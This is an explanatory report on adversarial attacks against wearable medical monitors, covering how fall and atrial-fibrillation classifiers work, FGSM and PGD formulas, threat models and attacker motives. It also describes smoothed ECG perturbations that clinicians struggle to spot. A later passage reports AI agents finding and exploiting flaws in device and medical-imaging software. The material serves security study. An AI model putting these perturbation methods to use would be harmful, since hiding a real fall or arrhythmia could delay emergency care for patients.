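# Adversarial manipulation of medical monitoring devices and the risk of delayed emergency response

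## How a wearable monitor turns a signal into an alert, and how that can be misled

A wearable medical monitor uses software to track a signal from the body and raise an alert when the signal suggests trouble. Smartwatches that detect falls and irregular heartbeats are the most familiar kind. Others include chest straps and adhesive patches that record heart activity for hours or weeks. The alert may go to the wearer, a relative, a clinician or an emergency service. These devices rely on a classifier, a program that sorts stretches of signal into categories such as "fall" and "no fall". Makers once wrote the classifier's rules by hand, but they increasingly train it on examples.

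A person who knows enough about a trained classifier can often compute a change to its input that a human wouldn't notice but that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers have documented this weakness well, first in image recognition and later in medical signals. In a monitor, such a change could hide a real fall or a dangerous heart rhythm, so that nobody comes, or raise an alert for an event that never happened. It is harder to say how much of this could happen to somebody wearing a real device, because the classifier is only one of the steps between the wearer's body and the person who answers the call.

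### From a fall to a phone call

Suppose an eighty-year-old woman wearing a watch trips in her hallway. The watch's inertial sensor includes an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes, and usually a gyroscope, which measures rotation. As she falls, the accelerometer's reading drops towards zero. It jumps when she hits the floor, and if she then lies still, it settles at 1 g, the steady pull of gravity.

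*The Impact of the Accelerometer Sampling Rate* (Villa and Casilari, 2025) describes a typical way of processing accelerometer readings. Software converts the readings into units of gravity, filters out movement too fast for the chosen sampling rate to represent, and combines the three axes into a single magnitude, √(aₓ² + a_y² + a_z²), which does not depend on the device's orientation. It then extracts the four seconds around the largest peak as a window, the stretch of signal that the classifier judges at one time. At the recommended rate of 20 readings a second, the window contains 80 magnitude values.

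The simplest way to judge those numbers is a threshold rule, for instance that a large spike followed by stillness counts as a fall. Such a rule uses little battery power, and an engineer can tell from it exactly when it will fail. To build a learned classifier, a training program instead adjusts a model's internal weights until its outputs match the labels on many windows of falls and everyday movements. Learned classifiers are generally more accurate, as Villa and Casilari note, but need more computation. Some designs combine the two, using a threshold to pick out suspicious moments and a learned model to check them. Nobody specified the boundary that a learned model draws between a fall and a jump, and it is hard to inspect.

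Google's Pixel Watch uses a learned detector to recognize falls. According to *How Google Pixel Watch knows when you fall* (Cormie, 2023), its engineers gathered data from people losing their balance on laboratory rigs, simulated the physics of falls they had seen on video, and hired stunt performers to fall while wearing the watch. Several hundred people then wore the watch for over a year, during activities including swimming and burpees, to check that vigorous exercise did not trigger the detector.

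When a watch classifies a window of sensor data as a fall, it does not call for help immediately. According to Apple, an Apple Watch first taps the wearer's wrist and sounds an alarm. If it detects that the wearer is moving, it waits for a response and does not call automatically. If the wearer has been immobile for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown with an alert that grows louder, then calls emergency services, plays a recorded message and gives the wearer's coordinates. It messages emergency contacts afterwards. This works only if wrist detection is on and the watch, or a phone near it, has a connection. Google's version checks on the wearer after about 30 seconds of stillness and calls after about a minute. Garmin's version messages chosen contacts with the wearer's live location, so help depends on one of them seeing the message. *Garmin is bringing crucial life-saving and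 health features to several smartwatches* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Garmin's feature worked only during certain outdoor activities until a September 2026 update to one model.

Entrepreneur's *A Cincinnati Father Collapsed Alone at His House* describes a case in which the alert worked as intended. A man passed out while taking out the rubbish, and his watch detected the fall, got no response and called 911. Doctors later found blood clots in his lungs.

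### From an irregular heartbeat to a doctor

Atrial fibrillation is a common disorder in which the heart's upper chambers beat without coordination. The pulse becomes irregular and the risk of stroke rises, often without noticeable symptoms. Two kinds of signal can reveal it. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin and shows the shape of each beat. A photoplethysmogram (PPG) is recorded optically by a watch that shines green light into the wrist and measures how the returning light varies with blood volume. It shows when each pulse arrives, but much less about the heart activity that produced it.

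Apple (2020) explains how its watch uses tachograms and ECGs to check for an irregular heart rhythm. Every two to four hours, if the wearer is still enough, the watch records a tachogram, a plot of the time between heartbeats, and a classifier labels it regular or irregular. After one irregular reading, the watch takes readings more often, though never less than 15 minutes apart. If five out of six consecutive readings within 48 hours are irregular, the watch notifies the wearer; two regular readings before that point reset the count. The notification therefore comes at least an hour after the first irregular reading. It encourages the wearer to seek medical care, but the watch does not call anyone. The wearer can then record a 30-second ECG by holding a finger to the watch's crown, and a second classifier analyzes the recording.

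Since a 2021 update, the pulse classifier has been a convolutional neural network, a type of learned model that detects local patterns in a signal. Apple's summary filed with the US Food and Drug Administration, reproduced by Innolitics, reports that 124 of 140 people with atrial fibrillation received a notification and 290 of 292 people without it did not. Apple also warns in the summary that the lack of a notification does not rule out disease.

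Patches and chest straps record the ECG itself, for longer, and pass it through more devices. Rantula, Lipponen and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Neural Network for Interpreting Wearable Electrocardiogram Data in Atrial Fibrillation*, tested a strap that sent its signal by Bluetooth to a phone, which forwarded it to a neural network on another computer. The network labelled each ten-second window as fibrillation or flutter (a related rhythm), as neither, or as unreadable, and a further rule discarded detections shorter than 30 seconds. Even without any attack, the system detected 96.2% of the hours of fibrillation but only 55.8% of the hours of flutter. The team also lost the data of 9 of the 127 patients they had recruited because of faults in the phone application.

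In commercial services, a person usually reviews the classifier's output. In the trial that *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* describes, a deep-learning algorithm read the recordings from an ECG patch, trained technicians reviewed its candidate findings, and the company sent a report to the study team, with automated alerts for rhythms that needed action. Mayo Clinic offers a monitor that streams the heart rhythm to technicians in near real time. Philips cautions that describing its heart monitor as "connected" does not mean it transmits continuously, because mobile and Bluetooth links can both delay data.

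### Missed events and false alarms

A monitor can be wrong in two ways. A missed event is a real event that it does not report; a false alarm is an alert for an event that did not happen. Two ratios summarise how often each occurs:

sensitivity = events reported / all real events

specificity = non-events left unreported / all non-events

The best model that Villa and Casilari tested reached a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 99.6% on simulated falls and everyday movements. That specificity sounds close to perfect until one counts windows. A day contains 21,600 stretches of four seconds, and an error rate of 0.4% would produce about 86 false alarms. The true figure would be much lower, because their test movements included many that resemble falls and most of a real day does not. Still, the sum shows why makers put stillness checks, countdowns and five-out-of-six rules between the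 classifier and the call. (Accuracy in daily life is a separate matter from accuracy on a test set.)

The two errors have very different consequences for the wearer. If the device misses a fall, it doesn't tap her wrist, start a countdown or place a call, and the woman in the hallway waits until somebody finds her. If it raises a false alarm, she presses a button to cancel it, or a responder comes when she doesn't need one. This wastes time that another patient may have needed, but it doesn't delay her own help.

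The later steps in the path mostly guard against false alarms. A countdown lets the wearer cancel a false alert, but no equivalent step catches an alert that never started. Human review has the same gap wherever technicians see only what the algorithm has picked out. Having people read the full recording is not a dependable remedy either. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) compared technicians with an AI model on recordings from 14,606 patients, with panels of cardiologists judging a sample of the disputed and agreed findings. The technicians missed critical arrhythmias in 44.3 of every 1,000 patients and the model in 3.2, although the model raised more false alarms, 12 against 5 per 1,000 days of recording. These results give a hospital good reason to let the model read alone, but then nobody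 would check the stretches the model had passed as normal, where a deliberately hidden arrhythmia would be.

Counting rules also make it easier to delay a real alert than to trigger a false one. If a monitor sends an alert after five irregular readings but resets its count after two regular ones, misclassifying two irregular readings as regular can be enough to delay the alert, while a false alert requires five regular readings to be misclassified as irregular.

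False alarms can delay help indirectly, if people stop trusting the monitor. The international standard for medical alarms calls this alarm fatigue. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, which cites the standard, reports that under 23% of intensive-care alerts call for any intervention. The evidence that staff become slower is weaker than the term suggests. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) collected 396,011 alerts from three Swedish departments over two months, 85% of them technical ones such as a loose electrode. A nurse they interviewed spoke of "the boy who cried wolf". Yet staff confirmed the most severe alerts after a median of 11 seconds, and an extra 128 alerts an hour added one second to that. For less severe alerts, about five more an hour added a second.

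A study of hospitalised children had similar results. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that unimportant alerts in the previous two hours did not affect how fast nurses responded. Nurses responded to potentially lethal arrhythmias in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other conditions. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which conducted the study, gives an average of under a minute for important alerts.

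Unlike these professionals, a wearer can stop using the monitor. In *Inability to get up after falling*, a study of people over 90, one daughter said her mother refused a call alarm because she thought it would keep going off by mistake. This was one family and a manual alarm, so it proves little about watches, but it shows how loss of trust would probably work at home. The person would stop wearing the device, and it would then miss every later event.

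### What an adversarial example is

Noise, a loose strap or a poor model can cause either error by accident. An adversarial example causes one on purpose. Write x for a window of signal, which is a list of n numbers, and f(x) for the classifier's answer, which we take to be correct. An adversarial example is a changed window x′ such that

x′ = x + δ, with |δ| ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

while the true event stays the same. The added signal δ is the perturbation. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that an experiment allows the attacker. In most studies |δ| means the largest change to any single sample, so all n samples may move by up to ε at once.

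In an adversarial example, the true event must stay the same while the classifier's output changes. Here, the woman has fallen in both versions of the signal. Someone who takes off a watch and throws it on the floor may well cause a false alarm, but that is not an adversarial example, because the sensor has recorded a different event. A better classifier might or might not distinguish that event from a fall.

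A small change is harder to define for body signals than for pictures. Image researchers choose ε so that a person looking at the picture sees no difference. A cardiologist may look at an ECG, but hardly anybody looks at an accelerometer trace, so the limits there are physical. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a believable perturbation has to keep the signal continuous, stay within the sensor's range and agree with the other sensors on the same body. Keeping ε small does not guarantee any of these conditions.

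To find a harmful δ, an attacker can turn the method of training around. Training relies on a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that measures how wrong a classifier with weights θ is about a window x whose true label is y. The training program changes θ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves θ alone and changes x to make the loss large. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each sample in the window, how fast the loss rises as that sample increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every sample by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

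x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the sign of each gradient component, +1 or −1, and ignores its size. It takes little computation because it calculates the gradient only once, but this also makes it crude, since a direction that raises the loss at x may no longer do so a little further on.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps, of size α, and recalculates the direction after each one:

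xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

Here Π is the projection, which moves a sample back to the limit whenever a step carries it more than ε from its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on each of five images from 100,000 random starting points and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiments on images cannot establish whether this holds for body signals. If it does, PGD is a reasonable stand-in for a strong attacker, and a classifier that has withstood only FGSM has passed an easier test.

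### A worked example

A linear classifier is simple enough to follow by hand. In this example, its input is 30 seconds of ECG at 300 samples a second, so n = 9,000. It multiplies each sample by a weight, adds the results to a constant and reports atrial fibrillation if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01.

An attacker who wants to hide the arrhythmia moves each sample by 0.02, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each of these moves lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, which is negligible. All 9,000 push the same way, though, and together they lower it by

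9,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 1.8.

A recording that scored 0.9 now scores −0.9. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, its estimated probability of fibrillation drops from 71% to 29%, and the monitor sends no alert. A clearer case that scored 3 would drop to 1.2, and the classifier would still report it, so the attack works only on windows that lie within 1.8 of the boundary.

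Suppose instead that the same 0.02 is added to or subtracted from each sample at random, with equal probability. The effects largely cancel, so their sum averages zero and its typical size is 0.0002 × √9,000, or about 0.019, roughly 95 times smaller than the deliberate change. A monitor that copes well with ordinary sensor noise may therefore have no protection against a designed perturbation of the same amplitude. Training on noise does not help much. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise to a network's training images, the network still got between 86% and 90% of FGSM examples wrong, compared with 89% for the network without that training.

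"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives the general formula for the shift in a linear classifier's score as ε·m·n, where ε is the budget for changing each input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With the budget and weights fixed, a longer input produces a larger shift. The score would move by 0.6 for a ten-second ECG window but by only 0.016 for the 80 numbers of a fall window. This does not mean that fall detectors are safe, since a classifier with fewer inputs will usually give each of them a larger weight. In a test on handwritten digits, a linear model separated 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, which rose to 99% after FGSM, although the budget there was a quarter of the full range from black to white.

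This example differs from a working monitor in two ways. First, if neighbouring weights differ in sign, the perturbation is jagged, and the monitor's own filter may remove much of it. Researchers have since designed smooth perturbations for ECGs, partly for that reason. Second, deep networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same explanation to hold, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts that assumption, finding that networks are considerably less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The example shows how imperceptible changes can add up, but why deep networks in particular are so easy to fool is still debated.

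### What the attacker has to know

Both formulas contain θ, so an attacker needs the model's weights to use them directly. An attack that relies on full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the classifier's outputs and may have to feed it many trial windows to learn which changes matter. Most experiments on wearable signals assume white-box access, which *Temporal Adversarial Attacks* identifies as one of the field's main weaknesses. The success rates in these experiments are better treated as a worst case than as a forecast.

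An attacker who lacks the model's weights can build a perturbation on a substitute model and use it against the real one, though such transfer attacks have uneven success. An image classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and 64% against the weaker black-box and transfer attacks. With wearables, the perturbation may also have to transfer from one person to another or from one part of the body to another. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* collected success rates from 0% to 80% for transfer between sensors.

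Attacking a live signal also poses a timing problem that attacking a still image does not. FGSM and PGD compute a perturbation from the window they alter, so an attacker cannot use them to prepare for an impact that has not happened yet. A universal perturbation, one fixed δ that works on many different windows, would avoid this because the attacker could prepare it in advance. The linear classifier above has one automatically, because its weights are the same for every recording and so the same pattern of ups and downs lowers every score by 1.8. For a deep network, the attacker has to search for such a pattern and may not find a good one.

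Data poisoning happens earlier still, when the attacker corrupts the classifier's training examples so that the finished monitor makes the desired mistake on signals nobody has tampered with. To do this, the attacker must be able to add or alter training data. Cormie mentions that Pixel Watch owners can choose to share their motion data to improve fall detection. An attacker could conceivably exploit a program like this, though how much a few dishonest contributors could achieve would depend on how the maker screens the data.

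## Who might tamper with a monitor, and at what point

An attacker has to perturb the signal before the classifier reads it, so where they can do this depends on where the classifier runs. A watch that classifies falls itself sends out only the alert. Someone who breaks into the paired phone may be able to block or forge that alert, but cannot change the classification. The chest strap that Rantula and colleagues tested sends its raw ECG through a phone to another computer, which exposes the signal at every stage of transmission.

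Newaz, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems*, describe a longer path. Several medical devices send their readings by radio to a phone, laptop or watch, which forwards them to a database. A central computer then runs the classifier, may adjust the treatment automatically, and informs the doctor. Each stage of such a path makes different demands on an attacker:

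| Point of access | Proximity | Knowledge or means | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body and sensor | Touching the device or near it | How the sensor responds, and enough about the classifier to design the change | During the event |
| Firmware (the device's built-in software) | Holding the device, or remote if a network flaw allows it | The firmware and a way past its protections | Any time before the event |
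| Radio link | Within radio range | The protocol and a way past any encryption | While data are passing |
| Phone app | Holding the unlocked phone, or remote | A password or a software flaw | Before the data pass through |
| Cloud classifier | Anywhere | A password, a flaw or inside access | Before the classifier reads the signal |
| Training data | Anywhere | How the maker collects, labels and screens examples | Before training, perhaps months ahead |

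Attacks on the sensor are the hardest to time. A fall lasts a second or two and is unpredictable, so the attacker must either stay close to the wearer or leave behind something that works unattended. An irregular rhythm may last for days, which gives the attacker more chances to interfere but also more readings to falsify. To hide constant fibrillation under Apple's five-out-of-six rule, the attacker would have to falsify at least two of every six readings for as long as it lasted.

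An attacker can target a cloud classifier from anywhere, but an outsider who doesn't know the model has to learn about it by trial and error. One black-box method estimates the gradient by slightly raising and then lowering each sample and comparing the classifier's scores. For a 30-second ECG with 9,000 samples, each estimate takes 18,000 queries, which would require 150 hours if each query had to be a new 30-second recording. A fall detector's 80-number window needs only 160 queries, and newer search methods need far fewer queries than this one, but a service can limit how often anyone can send them.

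Poisoning the training data requires no contact with the victim. Newaz and colleagues distinguish between adding new examples, altering existing ones and tampering with the training algorithm. Adding examples is the least demanding, since the attacker needs no access to the existing data. However, the resulting errors may affect every wearer, so the maker is more likely to notice them, and poisoning is a poor way to target one person.

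An attacker with only partial knowledge of a monitoring system can do some damage. Newaz and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew roughly what range of values each device produces. They tested attacks on a simulated system that combined data from eight kinds of device to recognise 11 conditions and activities. Attacks meant to cause any error cut the classifier's accuracy by 32.27%, but attacks meant to produce one chosen answer succeeded only 20.43% of the time. Hiding a fall or a dangerous heart rhythm is closer to the second task, because misreporting one emergency as another would still bring help.

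### What the experiments take for granted

Most published experiments begin after the attacker has gained access. The best evidence for this is *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a survey posted as a preprint in January 2026. It covers attacks on classifiers of signals recorded over time and on software that learns by trial and reward. The survey team searched five databases for work from 2019 to 2025, found 847 records, and kept 127 papers after removing duplicates and screening abstracts, then full texts. Two people screened the abstracts independently and agreed closely (κ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

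The team scored each paper from 1 to 3 for the realism of its threat model, meaning what it assumes the attacker can do. A paper scored 1 if the attacker could write any change straight into the model's input, 2 if the changes respected physical limits but existed only on a computer, and 3 if the researchers had tested the attack physically under realistic constraints. The mean was 1.7, so at most 35% of the papers can have scored 3, and only if all the others scored 1. The scores cover a broad field, in which 14 of the 127 papers dealt with medical or financial signals and 23 with reinforcement learning.

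According to the survey, purely digital attacks made classifiers err on 85% to 98% of inputs, and physical attacks succeeded 70% to 97% of the time. The physical results come from WiFi and radar systems, which sense movement from across a room, while many of the digital results come from sensors worn on the body. The difference between the ranges therefore doesn't show how much effectiveness an attack loses when it moves from computer to hardware. The survey found no peer-reviewed hardware test of an adversarial attack on worn inertial sensors.

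The survey's summaries need checking against the original papers. The survey has not been peer reviewed, and one table caption still labels red entries as "newly verified references", which suggests that the checking was unfinished. It also describes attacks on medical signals as largely theoretical and credits only WiFi and radar studies with rigorous physical tests. Yet *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (Ono, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) had already reported injecting adversarial signals into the ECG of a live volunteer. The survey does not mention this test, though one could argue about whether it was rigorous enough to count.

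### Who would want to, and which error they would want

Ono and colleagues imagined a health service in which wearables send ECGs to a central classifier, and named four groups that would have a reason to carry out such an attack: patients, hospital staff, device manufacturers, and outside organisations such as pharmacies and insurers.

Hospital staff who tampered with a monitor would usually want false alarms, because an invented arrhythmia justifies more billable tests and procedures. Staff maintain the devices before patients receive them and may know how the classifier works. They are also the people who would otherwise notice something odd in the trace. Ono and colleagues concluded that their attack would need an insider of this kind. Even with full knowledge of the model, they added only three to five false abnormal beats in 40 attempts.

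A manufacturer might hide extra circuitry in its devices to cause false alarms and share the resulting profits with a hospital. No other attacker has as much access to the device. But a company that also writes the classifier has little use for adversarial examples, since it can make the classifier give whatever answer the company wants.

Patients may also tamper with their own monitors, usually to make them miss an event. Ono and colleagues suggest that a patient might disguise an arrhythmia as a normal rhythm to avoid paying for treatment. A patient who cheats a dose monitor has the same aim. The patient has access to the device all day but would probably have to work without knowledge of the model. If the deception succeeds, the patient doesn't get help.

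Pharmacies and insurers rarely touch the device, so Ono and colleagues treat them as accomplices rather than attackers. This puts the two in one category, although a pharmacy gains from extra diagnoses and an insurer that pays for treatment gains from missed ones.

The financial argument comes from work on medical images. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Some American doctors already "upcode", or choose the billing codes that pay the most. If an insurer responded by requiring an algorithm to confirm each diagnosis before it paid, a dishonest dermatologist could alter photographs of borderline moles so that the algorithm approved surgery. Experts disagree about borderline cases, so a human reviewer would struggle to prove fraud. Finlayson and colleagues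 also describe an insurer that alters mildly abnormal eye scans to avoid paying for operations, and a drug company that adjusts the scans in its own trial. In a trial that counted arrhythmias recorded by a patch, such a company would benefit if the patch missed events in patients who took its drug.

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) made the argument to a policy audience in the journal Science. Adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact outside research, according to a summary of the article by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019), so the article relied on what was already happening in insurance billing. Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) explains that insurers were using machine learning to approve or refuse claims, and that doctors and hospitals were learning by trial and error which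 combinations of codes got through. Finlayson could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers for approvals. The evidence for a motive is strong, but it comes from insurance claims, and extending it to body signals is a prediction.

None of these people profits from a late ambulance. If a patient or an insurer hides an arrhythmia to save money, the delay in emergency care is a side effect. Someone who wanted help to come late would need the monitor to miss an event. Ono and colleagues do not discuss anyone with that aim, such as an abusive partner, a relative or a criminal. A partner or relative at home would have as much physical access to the monitor as a nurse, though usually much less technical knowledge.

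Finlayson thought it unlikely that anyone would use adversarial attacks to injure people. According to the FAQ, security researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, but few people seemed motivated to do it. Asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in healthcare, Finlayson answered "Nowhere close!" and was far more concerned about problems such as models failing on new groups of patients. The pacemaker comparison is reasonable, but it is one researcher's impression, and if somebody did delay a rescue this way, the death might well look natural.

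### Why not just take the watch away?

Anyone close enough to alter a monitor's signal can usually defeat the monitor more simply by removing it, draining its battery or blocking the alert. None of these requires any knowledge of the classifier. People have raised the same objection to adversarial examples from the start. Researchers altered stop signs to fool self-driving cars, but *Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that covering the sign or taking it down would be easier.

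Evidence about real attackers supports the objection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had presented as real-world attacks. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. Software that detects network intruders has faced determined opponents for years, yet *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues' finding of no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade it. Crude changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

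Simple sabotage may arouse no more suspicion than a perturbation would. In an ordinary home, a flat battery has an innocent explanation, because people forget to charge things. Apps also fail by themselves, as the one in Rantula and colleagues' study did. If someone is checking for gaps in the data, however, a perturbation is harder to detect than a missing watch.

Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no compelling example of a real product whose attackers would need a change that no human could detect. They accepted, however, that a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. This would matter most to someone who had to falsify a monitor's readings for months.

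A perturbation makes more sense when the attacker needs a usable record. A patient who hopes to appear healthy, or a company that needs good trial results, gains nothing from a blank recording. Submitting somebody else's can fail with images. Finlayson and colleagues explain that eye scans and X-rays are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch a swap by comparing each new image with the patient's earlier ones. A perturbed image would pass this check because it still shows the right person. For heart or movement recordings, perturbation has this advantage over a swap only if someone makes such a comparison.

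People may also prefer small changes because they feel less like fraud. In the FAQ, Finlayson suggests that doctors who would never send an insurer a fake image might be comfortable rotating a real one, or choosing the most favourable of several. Watch wearers face the same temptation, since they can record several ECGs and show the doctor only the best. This is not an adversarial example in the narrow sense of a perturbed input, because the signal is unaltered. But Finlayson notes that under a broader definition, which many researchers use, even choosing among genuine images counts as an adversarial attack if the aim is to sway the classifier.

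Even an attacker who wants a normal-looking record may not need a perturbation. Someone who fully controls the firmware or the cloud service could replace the signal with a healthy stretch from the same wearer, without knowing anything about the classifier. Perturbations are most useful to an attacker who can add to a signal but not replace it, which mainly means one working at the sensor. For ECGs, attacks at the sensor have not yet produced a normal-looking record. Ono and colleagues concede that their injected signals were prominent enough to make a specialist suspicious just from looking at the trace.

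An even simpler way to commit fraud is to leave the signal alone and falsify the bill. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020* includes the case of a nurse who billed for an office visit when the patient had only received a tetanus booster. The bill was coded for back pain, which the patient denied having. People who can invent a diagnosis on paper have no reason to tamper with a sensor until an insurer asks for the recording and runs its own classifier on it.

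### Whether AI agents lower the skill required

Breaking into firmware, an app or a server used to require a specialist, but AI is changing that. In November 2026 the security company Forescout published a test of a tool built around Claude models. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) reports that the test confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them new, in ten networking stacks, the software that devices use to communicate over a network. Some medical devices use these stacks. The work took about 10 hours of automated analysis and 80 hours of validation, compared with roughly nine months for an earlier manual study, and the models cost between $1,200 and $2,300 to run.

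The 90 hours do not include the earlier investigations that Forescout's researchers drew on to write the tool's scanning rules. The tool rediscovered only 33 of the 82 known flaws used for comparison, and it did worse on design errors than on memory-handling errors. When the source code was unavailable, as it usually is for outsiders studying a commercial device, automated inspection cost about six times as much. Forescout's research chief, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours*, said that AI "did not eliminate the need for expert vulnerability researchers".

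Another Forescout test is more relevant to beginners. In 2026, the company tested 50 AI models on general software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. All of them completed basic vulnerability research, and half could write a working exploit by themselves. A year earlier, 93% had failed to write exploits. The best models didn't need elaborate prompts, so inexperienced attackers could use them.

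Intruders have already used AI agents to attack medical software. UA.News' *Amazon заявила, що ШІ-агенти за 11 хвилин знайшли уразливість нульового дня*, a Ukrainian account of an Ars Technica story, relays Amazon's description of an attack on a medical-imaging program at an East Asian university. The agents took about 11 minutes to go from studying the program's interface to writing files anywhere on the server through a previously unreported flaw. They gained full control in a later session. They failed against a different server after more than 16 hours. The compromised machine was an imaging server rather than a monitor. The operators had asked for control of it, and there was no sign that they were targeting patients.

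Because all of this concerns software, it makes the firmware, app and cloud stages easier to attack but doesn't help an attacker get physically close to the wearer. It also gives attackers no particular reason to use perturbations, because an intruder who controls an app or a server can often suppress the alert instead.

Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, even as more are found. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports a count by the security firm VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI assistance, attackers had demonstrably exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. However, attackers are getting faster, and the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80 in a year. Some of the products in Forescout's study also no longer have a vendor to repair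 them.

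## Computer experiments on heart recordings

Most of what researchers know about hiding an irregular heart rhythm from a classifier comes from stored recordings. They take ECGs with a known diagnosis, use a program to alter the data, and check whether the classifier's output changes. These experiments assume that an attacker already has access and measure how far the classifier's output would then mislead people.

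### Smooth perturbations

*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) uses 8,528 recordings from a 2017 research competition. Each lasts between nine seconds and about a minute and comes from a single lead (one electrical view of the heart), as in a smartwatch recording. The set has 5,076 normal recordings, 758 of atrial fibrillation, 2,415 of some other rhythm and 279 that are too noisy to classify. The team trained a 13-layer convolutional network from the competition on 90% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. Its average accuracy on the three rhythm classes was 88%.

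Ordinary PGD fooled this network but left visible traces. Its equal-sized steps leave many samples at the limits of the budget, +ε and −ε, so the added signal jumps between the two. On a printed ECG this looks like a small square wave on top of the heartbeat. A doctor would probably notice it, because a heart doesn't produce square waves.

An obvious remedy is to smooth the finished perturbation by replacing each sample with a weighted average of its neighbours. But the classifier may have been responding to exactly the rapid ups and downs that averaging removes. Han and colleagues therefore put the smoothing inside the search:

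x′(u) = x + (1/m) Σᵢ (u ∗ Kᵢ)

Here u is a raw perturbation as long as the recording, and each Kᵢ is one of m Gaussian kernels, bell-shaped sets of weights that add up to 1. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which slides the kernel along u and takes the weighted average at every point. A neighbour j samples away gets a weight proportional to exp(−j²/2σ²), so a kernel with a larger σ smooths more. PGD then adjusts u instead of the recording:

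uₜ₊₁ = Π[uₜ + α · sign(∇ᵤL(θ, x′(uₜ), y))]

The projection Π keeps every value of u between −ε and +ε. An average of such values also lies in this range, so the smoothed perturbation stays within the budget too. The loss depends on u only through the averages, so changes that the averaging removes do not help the search. If u alternates between +ε and −ε from one sample to the next, the averages are near zero and have little effect on the classifier, but averaging preserves most of a long positive stretch.

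The attack made the network mislabel 74% of the test recordings that it had first classified correctly. For most classes, any wrong label counted as a success. For atrial fibrillation, Han and colleagues counted only the label "normal", which would keep a monitor from sounding an alarm.

The 74% success rate covers all four classes, and atrial fibrillation contributes little to it. A tenth of the data would contain about 850 recordings, about 76 of them of atrial fibrillation, so the success rate for hiding fibrillation could be well above or below 74%. Han and colleagues show that the attack can work in both directions. In one example the network classified a normal rhythm as atrial fibrillation, and in another it classified atrial fibrillation as normal, each time with 100% confidence.

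Two clinicians, a medicine specialist and a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then compared 250 altered recordings with the originals. On average, they judged that both recordings belonged to the same class in 246.5 of the pairs. In a separate test, they correctly picked out the altered recording in 95% of pairs made with ordinary PGD and 62% of pairs made with smooth perturbations, where guessing would give 50%. The preprint calls the smooth examples "indistinguishable to cardiologists", which is a little too strong, since the heart specialist picked out 65% of them. However, that specialist could compare each altered recording with its original, which a technician reviewing a patient's recording could not do.

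Judging by the 246.5 pairs, a doctor who read the altered trace would nearly always have reached the original diagnosis, so this attack is mainly a danger when no doctor reads the trace.

Han and colleagues also tested how exact a perturbation has to be. They made 1,000 versions of one adversarial example by adding a little random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them. It also misclassified recordings that joined the left half of one version to the right half of another. Across the test set, noisy copies still fooled the network for 87.6% of the recordings on which the attack had originally worked. An attack delivered through real equipment would need this kind of tolerance, because equipment never reproduces a waveform perfectly. But the noise in this test was small and artificial, and real equipment distorts signals in other ways.

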